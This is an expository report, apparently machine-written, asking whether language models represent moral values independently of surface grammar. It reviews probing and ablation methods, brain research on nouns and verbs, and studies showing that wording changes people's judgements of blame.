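# Does the representation of abstract values in language models depend on surface grammar?

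## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of writing, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions and refuse certain requests. During training, the network acquires ways of handling ideas like cruelty, fairness and harm. Programmers don't write these in, so interpretability researchers look for them by examining the numbers inside the network while it processes text. One open question is whether a value is represented the same way inside the network when the grammar around it changes.

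"She was cruel", "her cruelty" and "Was she cruel?" all concern the same fault in the same person, but the statement asserts that she was cruel, the noun phrase takes it for granted, and the question leaves it open. A model should therefore represent the trait, its badness and the person it attaches to in the same way across all three, but distinguish at least whether anyone has claimed that she was cruel. A model that represented all three identically could not respond to the question differently from the statement.

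There are three broad answers to how models actually do this.

The representation of a value might depend on grammatical form. The network would then have one pattern for "was cruel" and another for "cruelty", each learned from the sentences where it usually occurs. In that case, a detector built on statements should fail on questions, and nonsense in a familiar sentence pattern should draw the familiar answer. Something like this happens with facts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of adverbs, verbs and names. The model could be answering "France" largely because of the word "Paris", so the example illustrates the prediction but doesn't prove it.

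The network might instead encode values by meaning alone. A detector built on "She was cruel" should then work unchanged on every other grammatical form, and removing the grammatical information should not make it less accurate.

The remaining possibility is that form and meaning are separate but overlapping components of the same vector (a list of numbers). If so, a detector built for one form should work on another, but less well, and removing one component should do limited damage to the other. There is decent support for this in ordinary sentences. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) removed from each sentence's vector what it shared with other sentences of the same grammatical pattern. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the pattern fell from 85% to 10%, while the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three nearest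 candidates rose from 85% to 90%. On a different similarity measure, though, the same removal did damage meaning, which suggests that the two components overlap. The study used sentences about travellers and inns, so it leaves open whether moral content behaves the same way.

### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens (in most chat models, only earlier ones), and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector by itself. Both add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

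h′ = h(previous layer) + Attention(h(previous layer))

h(this layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

A token's hidden state is its vector h after a given layer. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the last layer.

"Cruel" and "cruelty" enter the network as different tokens with different vectors, so the layers have to build any common representation. Acevedo and colleagues find such a build-up in DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, where the similarity between paraphrases is low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Studies of layer 2 and layer 30 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right.

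The result also depends on which token's vector a researcher uses, and averaging the vectors of several tokens will show less grammar. "Was she cruel?" ends in a question mark, while "She was cruel" ends in the value word, so a researcher has to pick one position or combine several. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens, which discards word order, grammatical similarity dropped from above 0.7 in every layer to as low as about 0.4, and similarity of meaning rose.

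### Reading a value from a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states without changing the model. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from their vectors.

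High accuracy can mislead, because a probe can memorise its training words. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested whether models group "walk" with "walked", which share a meaning, or "walked" with "jumped", which share a grammatical ending. As a control, they gave every word form a random label, trained an identical probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference, which they call selectivity, was between 0.4 and 0.6 for grammatical endings. For word identity it stayed close to zero, even though raw accuracy in early layers was 0.8 or higher, so without the control both properties would have looked equally well encoded.

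A cheaper way to read a property is to look for a direction, a vector along which the property varies. The usual recipe is the difference of means:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here "positive" means the hidden states of texts that have the property, and "negative" means the hidden states of texts that lack it. *VIAS* (2026), a method for making models comply with an organisation's values, builds one direction per value in this way from compliant and non-compliant responses. The example below uses invented numbers and only two dimensions to show the arithmetic, whereas real hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

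| Phrase | Hidden state | After ablation of v |
|---|---|---|
| She was cruel | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| her cruelty | (3, 7) | (−1.44, 1.08) |
| She was kind | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| her kindness | (0, 3) | (−1.44, 1.08) |

The two cruel phrases average (4, 6) and the two kind ones average (1, 2), so v = (3, 4). Grammar cancels out because each pair has one sentence and one noun phrase. Comparing only "She was cruel" with "her kindness" would have given (5, 2), which mixes cruelty with being a sentence but still separates those two phrases perfectly. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from less obvious versions of that mistake.

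Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers, adding up the products, and dividing by both lengths. A score near 1 means the directions are almost the same, and a score near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular. In the example, subtracting noun phrases from sentences gives a grammar direction of (2, −2). Its cosine with v is −0.14, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

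In a real model, the cosine between two directions has to be compared with what chance would produce. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts have specially arranged directions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016, so 0.14 would be well above chance. Noise in the estimates also limits how high the cosine can be. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimates the same direction twice, from two halves of the data. Differences of means agreed with each other at a cosine of 0.82, while directions from a regularised classifier agreed only at 0.29, although both methods separated the test items about equally well. If a "cruelty" direction from statements and one from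 questions have a cosine of 0.3, the cause could be grammar or just noisy estimates.

Lee and colleagues add that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. Some properties don't lie along a line. For example, models represent the days of the week in a circle.

### Changing a hidden state

To find out whether a direction does anything, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes a component or a direction and lets the computation carry on. For a hidden state x and a direction v the formula is:

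x − (x·v/|v|²)v

Here x·v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in x and v, and |v|² is the squared length of v. For "She was cruel", x·v = 5×3 + 5×4 = 35 and |v|² = 25, so the formula subtracts 1.4 times (3, 4) from (5, 5) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The last column of the table gives the results for all four phrases. "She was cruel" is now at the same point as "She was kind", so no probe could distinguish cruel from kind, but sentences and noun phrases are still separate. The distance between them has shrunk slightly, from 2.83 to 2.80, because v is not quite perpendicular to the grammar direction.

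Any ablation disturbs a network somewhat, so removing a random direction serves as a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run, but the behaviour under study remained. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of that behaviour.

Activation patching copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into its run on another to see whether the answer changes. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use minimal pairs, texts that differ in one controlled respect, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking". They run the "Mocking" version but copy in the output of one attention head from the "Comforting" version, then measure how far the probability shifts from words like "wrong" towards words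 like "acceptable". Both versions have the same number of tokens, so the positions line up. This is harder to arrange when the grammar changes, as between "She was cruel" and "her cruelty", so patching is better suited to studying changes of content than changes of grammar.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of vectors, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers can then ablate or strengthen single features. People or other models label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and a feature labelled "cruelty" may respond to the idea or just to the word.

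### Readable, used, stable

Three claims are easily confused, though none follows from the others: that a probe can read a value from the hidden state, that the model uses it, and that the model's behaviour stays the same when the wording changes.

The gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses is the best documented. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap is real but much narrower than the 27% suggests. That figure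 comes from a larger set of features, and with 16 features it was 13%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, it was 12% against 8.5%.

Information can also be readable from a network's activity but have little effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision networks that count objects, in which a probe reads the count accurately from late-layer activity that no longer affects the answer. It also describes middle-layer activity that flips the answer although a probe reads little from it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that category relations are often reasonably readable in the language model Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carry them only weakly control its word predictions. Liga and colleagues can read from hidden states whether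 a phrase concerns morality or something else, such as etiquette, but removing that information weakens the moral verdict by only a few per cent.

An ablation with no effect doesn't settle the matter either. As Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

Stable behaviour is also separate from having a common representation. A model could produce answers that condemn cruelty in every grammatical form while using a different mechanism for each. It could also have one distinct direction for cruelty and still give varying answers, because other parts of the network affect the output too.

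To test whether a probe's results are stable under new wording, researchers can either apply the old probe to that wording or train a new probe on it. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information is still there but arranged differently. If both fail, that kind of probe can no longer extract it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes to test the model's representation rather than the durability of a detector. Someone who has to rely on a safety filter after its release cares more about whether the old probe still works.

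The effect of an intervention can also vary with wording. Barez and colleagues propose a score equal to one minus the ratio of the effect's variance across paraphrases to its mean square. If ablating a feature shifts the answer by 0.4 on one paraphrase and 0.2 on another, the variance is 0.01, the mean square is 0.10 and the score is 0.9. Shifts of 0.3 and −0.3 give a score of zero.

### Three senses of "grammar"

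Studies that seem to disagree have sometimes varied different aspects of grammar. Grammatical category is the class a word belongs to. For example, "cruel" is an adjective and "cruelty" is a noun. Sentence form covers tense, mood and voice. "She is cruel" and "Was she cruel?" differ in tense and mood, while "They mocked her" and "She was mocked" differ in voice. Grammatical correctness is whether a sentence follows the rules of the language. "She were cruel" breaks a rule of standard English, but its meaning is still clear.

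Li and Subramani vary word endings, such as those for past tense or plural. Acevedo and colleagues and Shaib and colleagues work with part-of-speech templates, the sequence of grammatical categories in a sentence. Software can extract templates reliably, but they are only a proxy for structure because, as Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge, one template can cover two different structures. "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She read the label on the jar" have the same template, but "with a knife" describes the cutting, while "on the jar" describes the label. Haller and colleagues put typos, inverted word order, translation and negation on a single scale of how unfamiliar the text is to the model. That suits their question, but a probe's average decline along the scale doesn't show whether it would still work when "cruel" becomes "cruelty".

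Negation differs from the other items on that list because it reverses whether a statement is true. Changes of tense, mood or voice can also alter what a sentence commits its speaker to, and with it people's moral judgement. When a probe's score changes after such an edit, the researcher first has to check that the meaning has stayed the same.

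## Nouns and verbs in the human brain

Neuroscientists have studied a narrower version of this question for more than fifty years. They ask whether the human brain organises words by grammatical category or by meaning, usually by comparing nouns with verbs. In most experiments the nouns named objects and the verbs named actions, so a difference between the two sets could come from grammar or from meaning. Comparing "cruel" with "cruelty" inside a language model can raise the same problem.

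### Patients who lose one class of word

The first evidence came from people with brain damage. *A Place for Nouns and a Place for Verbs*, by Crepaldi, Berlingeri and colleagues, traces it to 1971, when Holmes, Marshall and Newcombe described a dyslexic patient who read nouns better than verbs. Later researchers found the same difference in picture naming, writing and spontaneous speech. They also found patients who could produce verbs but struggled with nouns.

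In 1991 the psychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Argye Hillis described two patients whose trouble with verbs depended on whether they were speaking or writing. In *Representation of Grammatical Categories of Words in the Brain*, Hillis and Caramazza (1995) report that HW did worse on verbs than on nouns when naming pictures or reading aloud, but not when writing, while SJD showed the same gap in writing but not in speech. A general loss of verb meanings would have affected both speech and writing. Caramazza and Hillis concluded that the brain retrieves the sounds and the spellings of words by separate mechanisms, each with its own record of grammatical category. Daniele and colleagues (1994) note that with words like "crack", which can be a noun or a verb, the patients had trouble producing the verb but not the noun, so they had not lost the sound or spelling of the word itself.

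But both patients had more trouble with verbs, which might simply be harder than nouns. Hillis and Caramazza answered that objection with a third patient, EBA, who had had two strokes. She understood spoken words almost perfectly but could name only 11% of 260 pictured objects. Her wrong answers contained many correct verbs. For a picture of scissors, she said "you use it when you're sewing, to cut".

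| Patient and task | Nouns correct | Verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| HW, naming pictures aloud | 53% | 20% |
| EBA, naming the same pictures aloud | 10% | 70% |
| EBA, naming words like "shed" from definitions | 19% | 75% |
| EBA, matching spoken words to pictures | 100% | 100% |
| EBA, matching written words to pictures | 98% | 43% |

Psychologists call such opposite patterns a double dissociation. If verbs were simply harder, brain damage could impair a patient's verbs and spare nouns, but not the reverse on the same pictures. EBA showed both patterns, as she was worse at nouns when speaking and at verbs when reading. Hillis and Caramazza took this as strong evidence that grammatical category organises the brain's knowledge of word forms, and that separate brain structures process nouns and verbs.

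That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A double dissociation shows that damage can affect two groups of words independently, but not which property defines the groups. Words like "shed" leave that question open. EBA could produce "shed" when the definition described what dogs do with their coats, but not when it described a small building for tools. The sound was the same, but grammatical category and meaning both differed, so a brain that sorted words into objects and actions would produce the same result. Her comprehension was good, so the damage affected her retrieval of a word's sound rather than her grasp of its meaning, but that retrieval could still depend on the kind of meaning.

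Hillis and Caramazza ruled out concreteness as the reason EBA recognised nouns better than verbs. When she had to decide whether written strings were real words, she recognised 16 of 21 concrete nouns and 16 of 21 abstract ones. The difference in meaning between objects and actions remained a possible explanation.

### Objects, actions and events

Some patients' problems followed meaning more closely than grammar. Crepaldi and colleagues describe a patient from a 1993 study by Damasio and Tranel who had trouble naming nouns, but who could name tools about as well as actions and failed mainly on animals and fruits. Words for tools and animals are both nouns, so the patient's difficulty depended on the kind of thing being named.

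Event nouns such as "theft" and "chase" offer a more systematic test, because they are grammatically nouns but resemble verbs in meaning. *Argument Structure and Morphological Factors in Noun and Verb Processing* (Garbin, Collina and Tabossi, 2012) describes a study of three Italian patients who had trouble with verbs. All three named object nouns better than event nouns, and their scores on event nouns and verbs did not differ. Italian event nouns usually carry an extra suffix, which might make them harder to produce, but another patient showed the same gap between object and event nouns after researchers controlled for the suffix.

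Caramazza, Kevin Shapiro and their colleagues nevertheless held that grammatical category matters in its own right, and turned to brain scans of healthy people. In *Dissociating neural correlates for nouns and verbs*, Shapiro, Mottaghy and colleagues (2005) found that German speakers had more activity in left frontal areas when they produced verbs, and more in the temporal lobes on both sides when they produced nouns. The pattern was similar for made-up words.

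Their best-known experiment used functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Ten people aged 19 to 25 said short phrases such as "many doors" or "he weeps", according to Harvard Gazette's *The first word on nouns and verbs* (2006). Shapiro, Moo and Caramazza (2006), in *Cortical signatures of noun and verb production*, found two regions more active for verbs, in the left prefrontal cortex and the left superior parietal lobule, and one more active for nouns, in the left inferior temporal lobe. The pattern held for made-up words ("he zibs", "the wugs"), for abstract words such as "idea" and "enjoy", and for irregular forms such as "geese".

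The results with made-up words are weaker evidence than they seem, because "to wug" suggests an action and "the wug" suggests a thing, so the phrase supplies some of the meaning that the researchers wanted to remove. Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014), in *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions*, raise this objection, as others had before them, and note that the researchers who used made-up words had not tested for such associations. The results with abstract words are harder to explain by meaning, since words like "idea" and "enjoy" don't refer to objects or bodily movements. But the participants had to fit each word into a phrase with the right ending. Making a noun plural and making a verb agree with "he" are different grammatical operations, and the scans could reflect that difference rather than separate storage of nouns and verbs.

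Shapiro and colleagues proposed that the regions represent "core conceptual properties" of nouns and verbs, not that they process pure grammar. Garbin and colleagues take this to mean that every noun refers to an identifiable thing and every verb to an event in time. On that reading, "the theft" presents an event as a thing, so it should activate the same areas as "the medal".

Vigliocco and colleagues hold the rival, emergentist position that the brain does not organise words by grammatical category, and that differences between nouns and verbs emerge from other cues. *Clustering the lexicon in the brain* (Crepaldi, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2013) describes how children are proposed to learn the categories. They start with names for typical objects and typical actions, then notice that the two kinds of word appear in different places in sentences and do different jobs, and build the categories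 from both cues. Differences between nouns and verbs should therefore be clearest for object nouns and action verbs. The account also allows category effects to grow when a task demands more grammatical processing, so it can accommodate Shapiro's results, but this flexibility makes it harder to refute.

Garbin and colleagues tested the two positions with event nouns. Twelve Italian speakers decided whether strings of letters were real words while in a brain scanner. The strings included object nouns like *medaglia* (medal), event nouns like *pianto* (crying) and verbs like *dormire* (to sleep), matched for frequency, concreteness, imageability, familiarity and length. Event nouns should have produced brain activity like that for verbs if only meaning mattered, or like that for object nouns if category mattered in Shapiro's sense. The activity partly overlapped with that for verbs but differed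 from both. Made-up words with noun or verb suffixes activated many of the same areas as the real words they resembled. Neither position predicted the whole pattern, though the details are uncertain with only twelve participants.

A possible middle position is that the brain responds to a word's role in combining with other words. Hernandez, Fairhall and colleagues (2014) argue in *Predication Drives Verb Cortical Signatures* that verb effects most likely come from predication, the property that lets a verb bind participants, such as a boy and a cake, into one event. Predication belongs to both grammar and meaning, so a clean division between them seems less realistic.

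### Abstract words

Words for values are mostly abstract, so the most relevant experiment here is the one that Moseley and Pulvermüller designed around abstract nouns and verbs. They chose four groups of 40 English words:

| | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | mouse, cheese, spade | peel, chomp, skate |
| Abstract | clue, jape, truce | faze, bide, glean |

They matched the groups for length, frequency, common letter sequences and the number of similarly spelled words. Ten other people rated the words for properties such as concreteness and relation to action. If grammatical category drives brain activity, nouns and verbs should differ in both rows of the table. If the contrast between objects and actions drives it instead, nouns and verbs should differ only in the concrete row.

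Eighteen right-handed native English speakers read the words silently in a scanner. Each word appeared for 150 milliseconds, at a rate of roughly one every two and a half seconds. The words were mixed with 200 filler words and 120 strings of hash marks. The participants had no grammatical task, which avoids the problem with Shapiro's phrases.

Moseley and Pulvermüller first examined the three areas that responded most strongly to words in general, all in the left frontal and central cortex. Concrete verbs produced more activity than concrete nouns in the central motor area (p about 0.03). For abstract words, the pattern across the three areas did not differ detectably between nouns and verbs (p about 0.46). A direct comparison showed that the noun–verb pattern differed between concrete and abstract words (p about 0.03). This third result is the most important because a difference can be significant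 in one group and not in the other even when it is the same size in both.

They then looked at areas that earlier studies had linked to nouns or verbs. Bedny and colleagues had reported stronger responses to verbs in three areas in and around the left temporal lobe, whether or not the words involved motion. Moseley and Pulvermüller found no such effect in any of the three. In two left frontal areas, nouns produced more activity than verbs overall, but mainly because of the concrete nouns, most of which were names of animals.

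Finding no difference between abstract nouns and verbs is weak evidence that none exists. With 18 people and the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Passive reading may have made a small effect harder to detect. In a surprise memory test afterwards, participants recognised 76% of the words they had read but also claimed to recognise 57% of new ones. The data support the claim that meaning changes the size of the noun–verb difference, but they cannot show that the difference disappears for abstract words.

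Averaging activity across a brain area can also hide differences between words, because two words may produce the same average but different patterns within the area. Elli, Lane and Bedny (2019), in *A Double Dissociation in Sensitivity to Verb and Noun Semantics Across Cortical Networks*, therefore used a classifier to distinguish words by their activity patterns, much as a probe reads a property from a hidden state. Participants heard four types of verb (light emission, sound emission, hand actions and mouth actions) and four types of noun (birds, mammals, natural places and human-made places).

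The classifier distinguished the types of verb more accurately than the types of noun in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus. It did better on nouns in the left inferior parietal lobule, the precuneus and the inferior temporal cortex, and about equally well on both in the left inferior frontal gyrus. It also performed above chance on the word class that each area responded to less, so every area carried information about both classes.

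These results count against the idea that one common system treats all nouns and verbs alike. Verbs of light emission describe no bodily movement, so motor activity can't fully explain the verb results. But all the nouns named animals or places and all the verbs named events, and the experiment included no event nouns or abstract words like "truce". Elli and colleagues therefore show that the two sets of words have partly separate networks, but not that grammar separates them. Their findings are compatible with those of Moseley and Pulvermüller.

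### Pooling the studies

Damasio and Tranel also used patient studies to link nouns to the left temporal lobe and verbs to the left frontal lobe, but exceptions soon appeared. Crepaldi and colleagues' review mentions a patient with very extensive left frontal damage who still named more than 85% of verbs correctly, and a study of twelve patients with verb problems in which none had damage limited to the frontal lobe. *Noun and verb processing in aphasia*, which mapped patients' damage against their scores on closely matched nouns and verbs, also suggests that the division is not so simple. It reports wide temporal and parietal areas that support both classes, plus some frontal areas that appeared only for verbs.

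A 2013 meta-analysis by Crepaldi and colleagues collected 946 locations of peak activity from 36 brain-imaging studies, 454 for nouns and 492 for verbs. An algorithm grouped nearby peaks without using any information about word class. The researchers then checked whether each group contained more noun or verb peaks than chance would predict. Of the 32 groups with enough data, three had more noun peaks and one had more verb peaks. In another three, the word class with more peaks depended on the task. The remaining 25 showed neither pattern.

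The three noun groups were in the left angular gyrus, the left inferior parietal lobule and the right inferior frontal gyrus, and the verb group was in the right middle temporal gyrus. None of the four fits the older view that the temporal lobe handles nouns and the frontal lobe handles verbs. With 32 groups tested at a 5% threshold, one or two could pass by chance. The left inferior parietal result, with 12 noun peaks and 1 verb peak, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the verb result could be, because it only just reached the threshold.

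Crepaldi and colleagues conclude that the circuits for nouns and verbs are interleaved across a wide network, too closely for ordinary scans to separate. This would explain how damage can affect one class and spare the other even though scans show no consistent boundary. But their method may understate the separation, because many of the activation peaks came from comparing nouns or verbs with a baseline task. In such comparisons, areas that handle all kinds of words would show peaks for both classes.

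Chinese is a useful comparison because its words have few endings that mark them as nouns or verbs. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes* (Luo, Deng and Sun, 2026) pooled results from 23 publications. Its main analysis compared 8 sets of noun results with 15 sets of verb results, each measured against a baseline. Noun activity converged in the left parietal lobe, while verb activity converged in frontal areas on both sides and in areas further back. The analysis found no overlap between the two.

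Several features of the analysis could have exaggerated this separation, which looks much cleaner than the 2013 result. The verb data came from almost twice as many experiments as the noun data, which makes it easier to detect verb areas and harder to detect overlap. The final comparison used a lenient threshold with no correction for the number of locations tested. The tasks also differed, because some of the verb studies asked people to generate verbs, which requires search and selection as well as knowledge of verbs. Luo and colleagues say they cannot attribute the difference to grammatical class alone.

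The two meta-analyses do agree on one location, the left inferior parietal lobule. The centre of the 2013 noun group there is about 4 millimetres from the peak where Luo and colleagues found more convergence for nouns than for verbs. Elli and colleagues also found stronger responses to nouns in this lobule. The cause may be meaning, since Garbin and colleagues found that object nouns activated parts of the lobule more than either verbs or event nouns did. A region that responded to nouns as a grammatical class should have responded similarly to object nouns such as "medal" and event nouns such as "crying". This comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies used different tasks and their peaks within the lobule were not identical.

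### Recordings from inside the brain

Electrodes inside the brain measure activity far more precisely in time and space than a scanner can. Researchers record from people with epilepsy who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, so doctors, not researchers, decide where the electrodes go.

Sahin, Pinker and colleagues recorded from Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in language, while people read words or changed their grammatical form. Activity related to the word itself appeared after about 200 milliseconds, to grammar after about 320, and to sound after about 450. The sequence was the same for nouns and verbs, so the brain seems to apply one procedure to both, at least in this area.

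The most detailed evidence for a signal specific to word class concerns nouns and adjectives. Misra, Shih and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant neural representation of parts of speech in the human brain*, recorded from 1,801 electrodes in 20 patients as they read or heard pairs of words such as "green apple" and the reversed "apple green". The researchers matched the nouns and adjectives for length, number of syllables and frequency, and checked whether each electrode's response depended on word class or on something else, such as word length or whether the order was grammatical.

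At 14 electrodes, word class was the only factor with a significant effect, and 13 of these distinguished nouns from adjectives in both reading and listening. Eight were in a small part of the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye socket. The signal stayed the same when the word order changed, and it generalised across languages.

Those controls rule out many explanations based on the form of the words, but fewer based on meaning. All the nouns named animals or foods, while the adjectives described properties. A cell population that distinguished things from properties would therefore pass most of these tests. Misra and colleagues did compare animals with foods and concrete adjectives with abstract ones, and 8 of the 13 electrodes responded consistently across these subgroups. A stronger test would include nouns that name properties, such as "greenness" or "cruelty".

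Newer papers still disagree. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* reports individual neurons that encode parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words. *Cerebral Encoding of Word Classes is Distributed and Context-Dependent* (2026) argues against a fixed local code for word class. Both could be true if single neurons respond to word class but the neurons that respond are spread out and differ from sentence to sentence.

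### What carries over to language models

The designs of these studies apply to language models better than their findings do. Moseley and Pulvermüller's four groups of words follow the same plan as the earlier example with two cruel phrases and two kind ones. Their study also matched the words for frequency and length, a precaution worth copying where possible.

Event nouns could provide a more demanding test. Suppose a researcher builds a detector for wrongdoing from sentences like "he stole" and "they killed". If the detector tracks the act, it should also respond to "the theft" and "the killing", but not to "he strolled", which has the same grammar as "he stole". Misra and colleagues' checks for word order and language can be adapted in the same way.

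The dispute over "wug" also applies to nonsense sentences given to language models. When Shaib and colleagues give a model meaningless text in a familiar grammatical pattern, the pattern itself may suggest a meaning, as "to wug" suggests an action. A familiar answer therefore doesn't prove that the model is responding to grammar alone.

Language models are easier to study than brains in some ways. A researcher can test thousands of sentences, read every number in the hidden state, and remove a component and then restore it, whereas no one can undo a patient's stroke damage. Failing to find a difference in a model can therefore be stronger evidence than failing to find one in 18 readers. But testing thousands of sentences on one model still provides evidence about only that model, just as EBA's hundreds of answers were evidence about only one person.

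The brain areas that process nouns and verbs have no counterpart in a transformer, which passes both through the same layers and weights. A layer is a stage of computation, so finding a brain area that responds more to nouns gives no reason to expect a noun layer. The more useful idea from the brain studies is that two kinds of information can be separable without occupying separate places. In a model, they could be different directions in the same hidden state.

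## How wording changes moral judgement in people and in models

Changing a sentence's grammar can also change its meaning, so researchers have to decide in advance which rewordings should change a model's moral judgement.

| Original | Reworded | What the change does | Should the moral verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignited the napkin | The napkin was ignited by her | Shifts the emphasis | No |
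| She ignited the napkin | The napkin ignited | Leaves out who caused it | It may |
| He cheated | He is a cheater | Turns an act into a trait | Not on the act, but perhaps on the person |
| She lied to him | She will lie to him | Moves the act into the future | It may, because she can still decide not to |
| You may report it | You must report it | Turns a permission into a duty | Yes, because silence is now wrong |
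| She should report it | She should not report it | Reverses the claim | No, but a model that agreed should now disagree |

The standard for the rest of the report is that a model should change its verdict if and only if the rewording changes a morally relevant fact. "Verdict" means the model's judgement of the act or the person, not the word it answers with. For example, a model that favours reporting must answer the two sentences in the last row differently to keep the same verdict.

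Leaving out the agent is the hardest case to classify. "The napkin ignited" leaves open that someone ignited it. If the rest of the story makes it obvious who did, omitting the agent should barely change people's moral judgements, but it changes them quite a lot.

### Blame when the agent disappears

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". The two versions had the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for those who read the second. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation.

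In a second experiment, 179 students read a blame rating from an independent panel and answered only the question about money. The wording still changed their answers ($731 against $578). In a third, 589 people recruited online read about the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. They assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame after reading that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and 30% after reading that the snap unfastened and the bodice tore. The effect was about as large among people who also watched the video.

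The choice of verb can be evidence of intent. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs, as in "she toppled the candle". Readers who infer intent from such a verb are therefore relying on a real correlation, and aren't necessarily biased. This justification is weaker for people who had watched Timberlake themselves, although a six-second clip leaves some doubt about what he intended.

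The effect has replicated fairly well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large American sample and got the original results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. Neither team tested the change from active to passive with the agent still named, so the results don't show how much people's judgements change when only the emphasis does.

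Verb forms can also alter what readers think happened. *Strategies of blaming on social media* (Hansson et al., 2023) cites a 2011 study by Fausey and Matlock on descriptions of politicians' misdeeds. People were more likely to conclude that the politician had done something wrong when the description used forms like "was taking" rather than "took".

### "Don't cheat" and "don't be a cheater"

Changing a verb to a noun is closer to comparing "cruel" with "cruelty", but the best-known experiments measured people's behaviour, not their moral judgements. Bryan, Adams and Monin argued in *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (2013) that "cheater" links the act to a person's identity, and that people who want to think of themselves as honest will avoid cheating.

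In their largest experiment, they asked 99 people to flip a coin ten times at home and report the number of heads, and paid them a dollar for each head reported. An honest group should average about five.

| Instruction | Original, United States (99 people) | Replication, Japan (768 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 6.31 | 5.33 |
| "Please don't cheat" | 6.22 | 5.22 |
| "Please don't be a cheater" | 5.23 | 4.86 |

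The Japanese figures come from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. The noun again reduced the number of heads people claimed, but the gap between noun and verb was 0.22 standard deviations, down from 0.71 in the original study. They also cite a replication by Savir and Gamliel whose pooled estimate was 0.17. The original noun group had only 26 people, so the first estimate was probably much too high. The Japanese instructions were also closer to "don't lie" and "don't become a liar", and a survey found the noun version less familiar to Japanese speakers. To test whether the unfamiliar phrase had simply attracted more attention, Guo and colleagues made people attend to the verb version instead. That didn't reduce cheating.

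A related claim about voting has replicated less well. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues reported that a survey with phrases like "to be a voter" raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points compared with "to vote". Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, asked the same questions by telephone before primary elections in three American states. Turnout among 4,468 people was 30.1% with the noun and 31.1% with the verb. Three of the original researchers objected that people don't care enough about primary elections for their identity as voters to motivate them. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, therefore ran the test online the day before the 2016 presential election, with 2,219 registered voters. Turnout was again slightly lower with the noun (75.9%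 against 78.5%), a difference within the range of chance.

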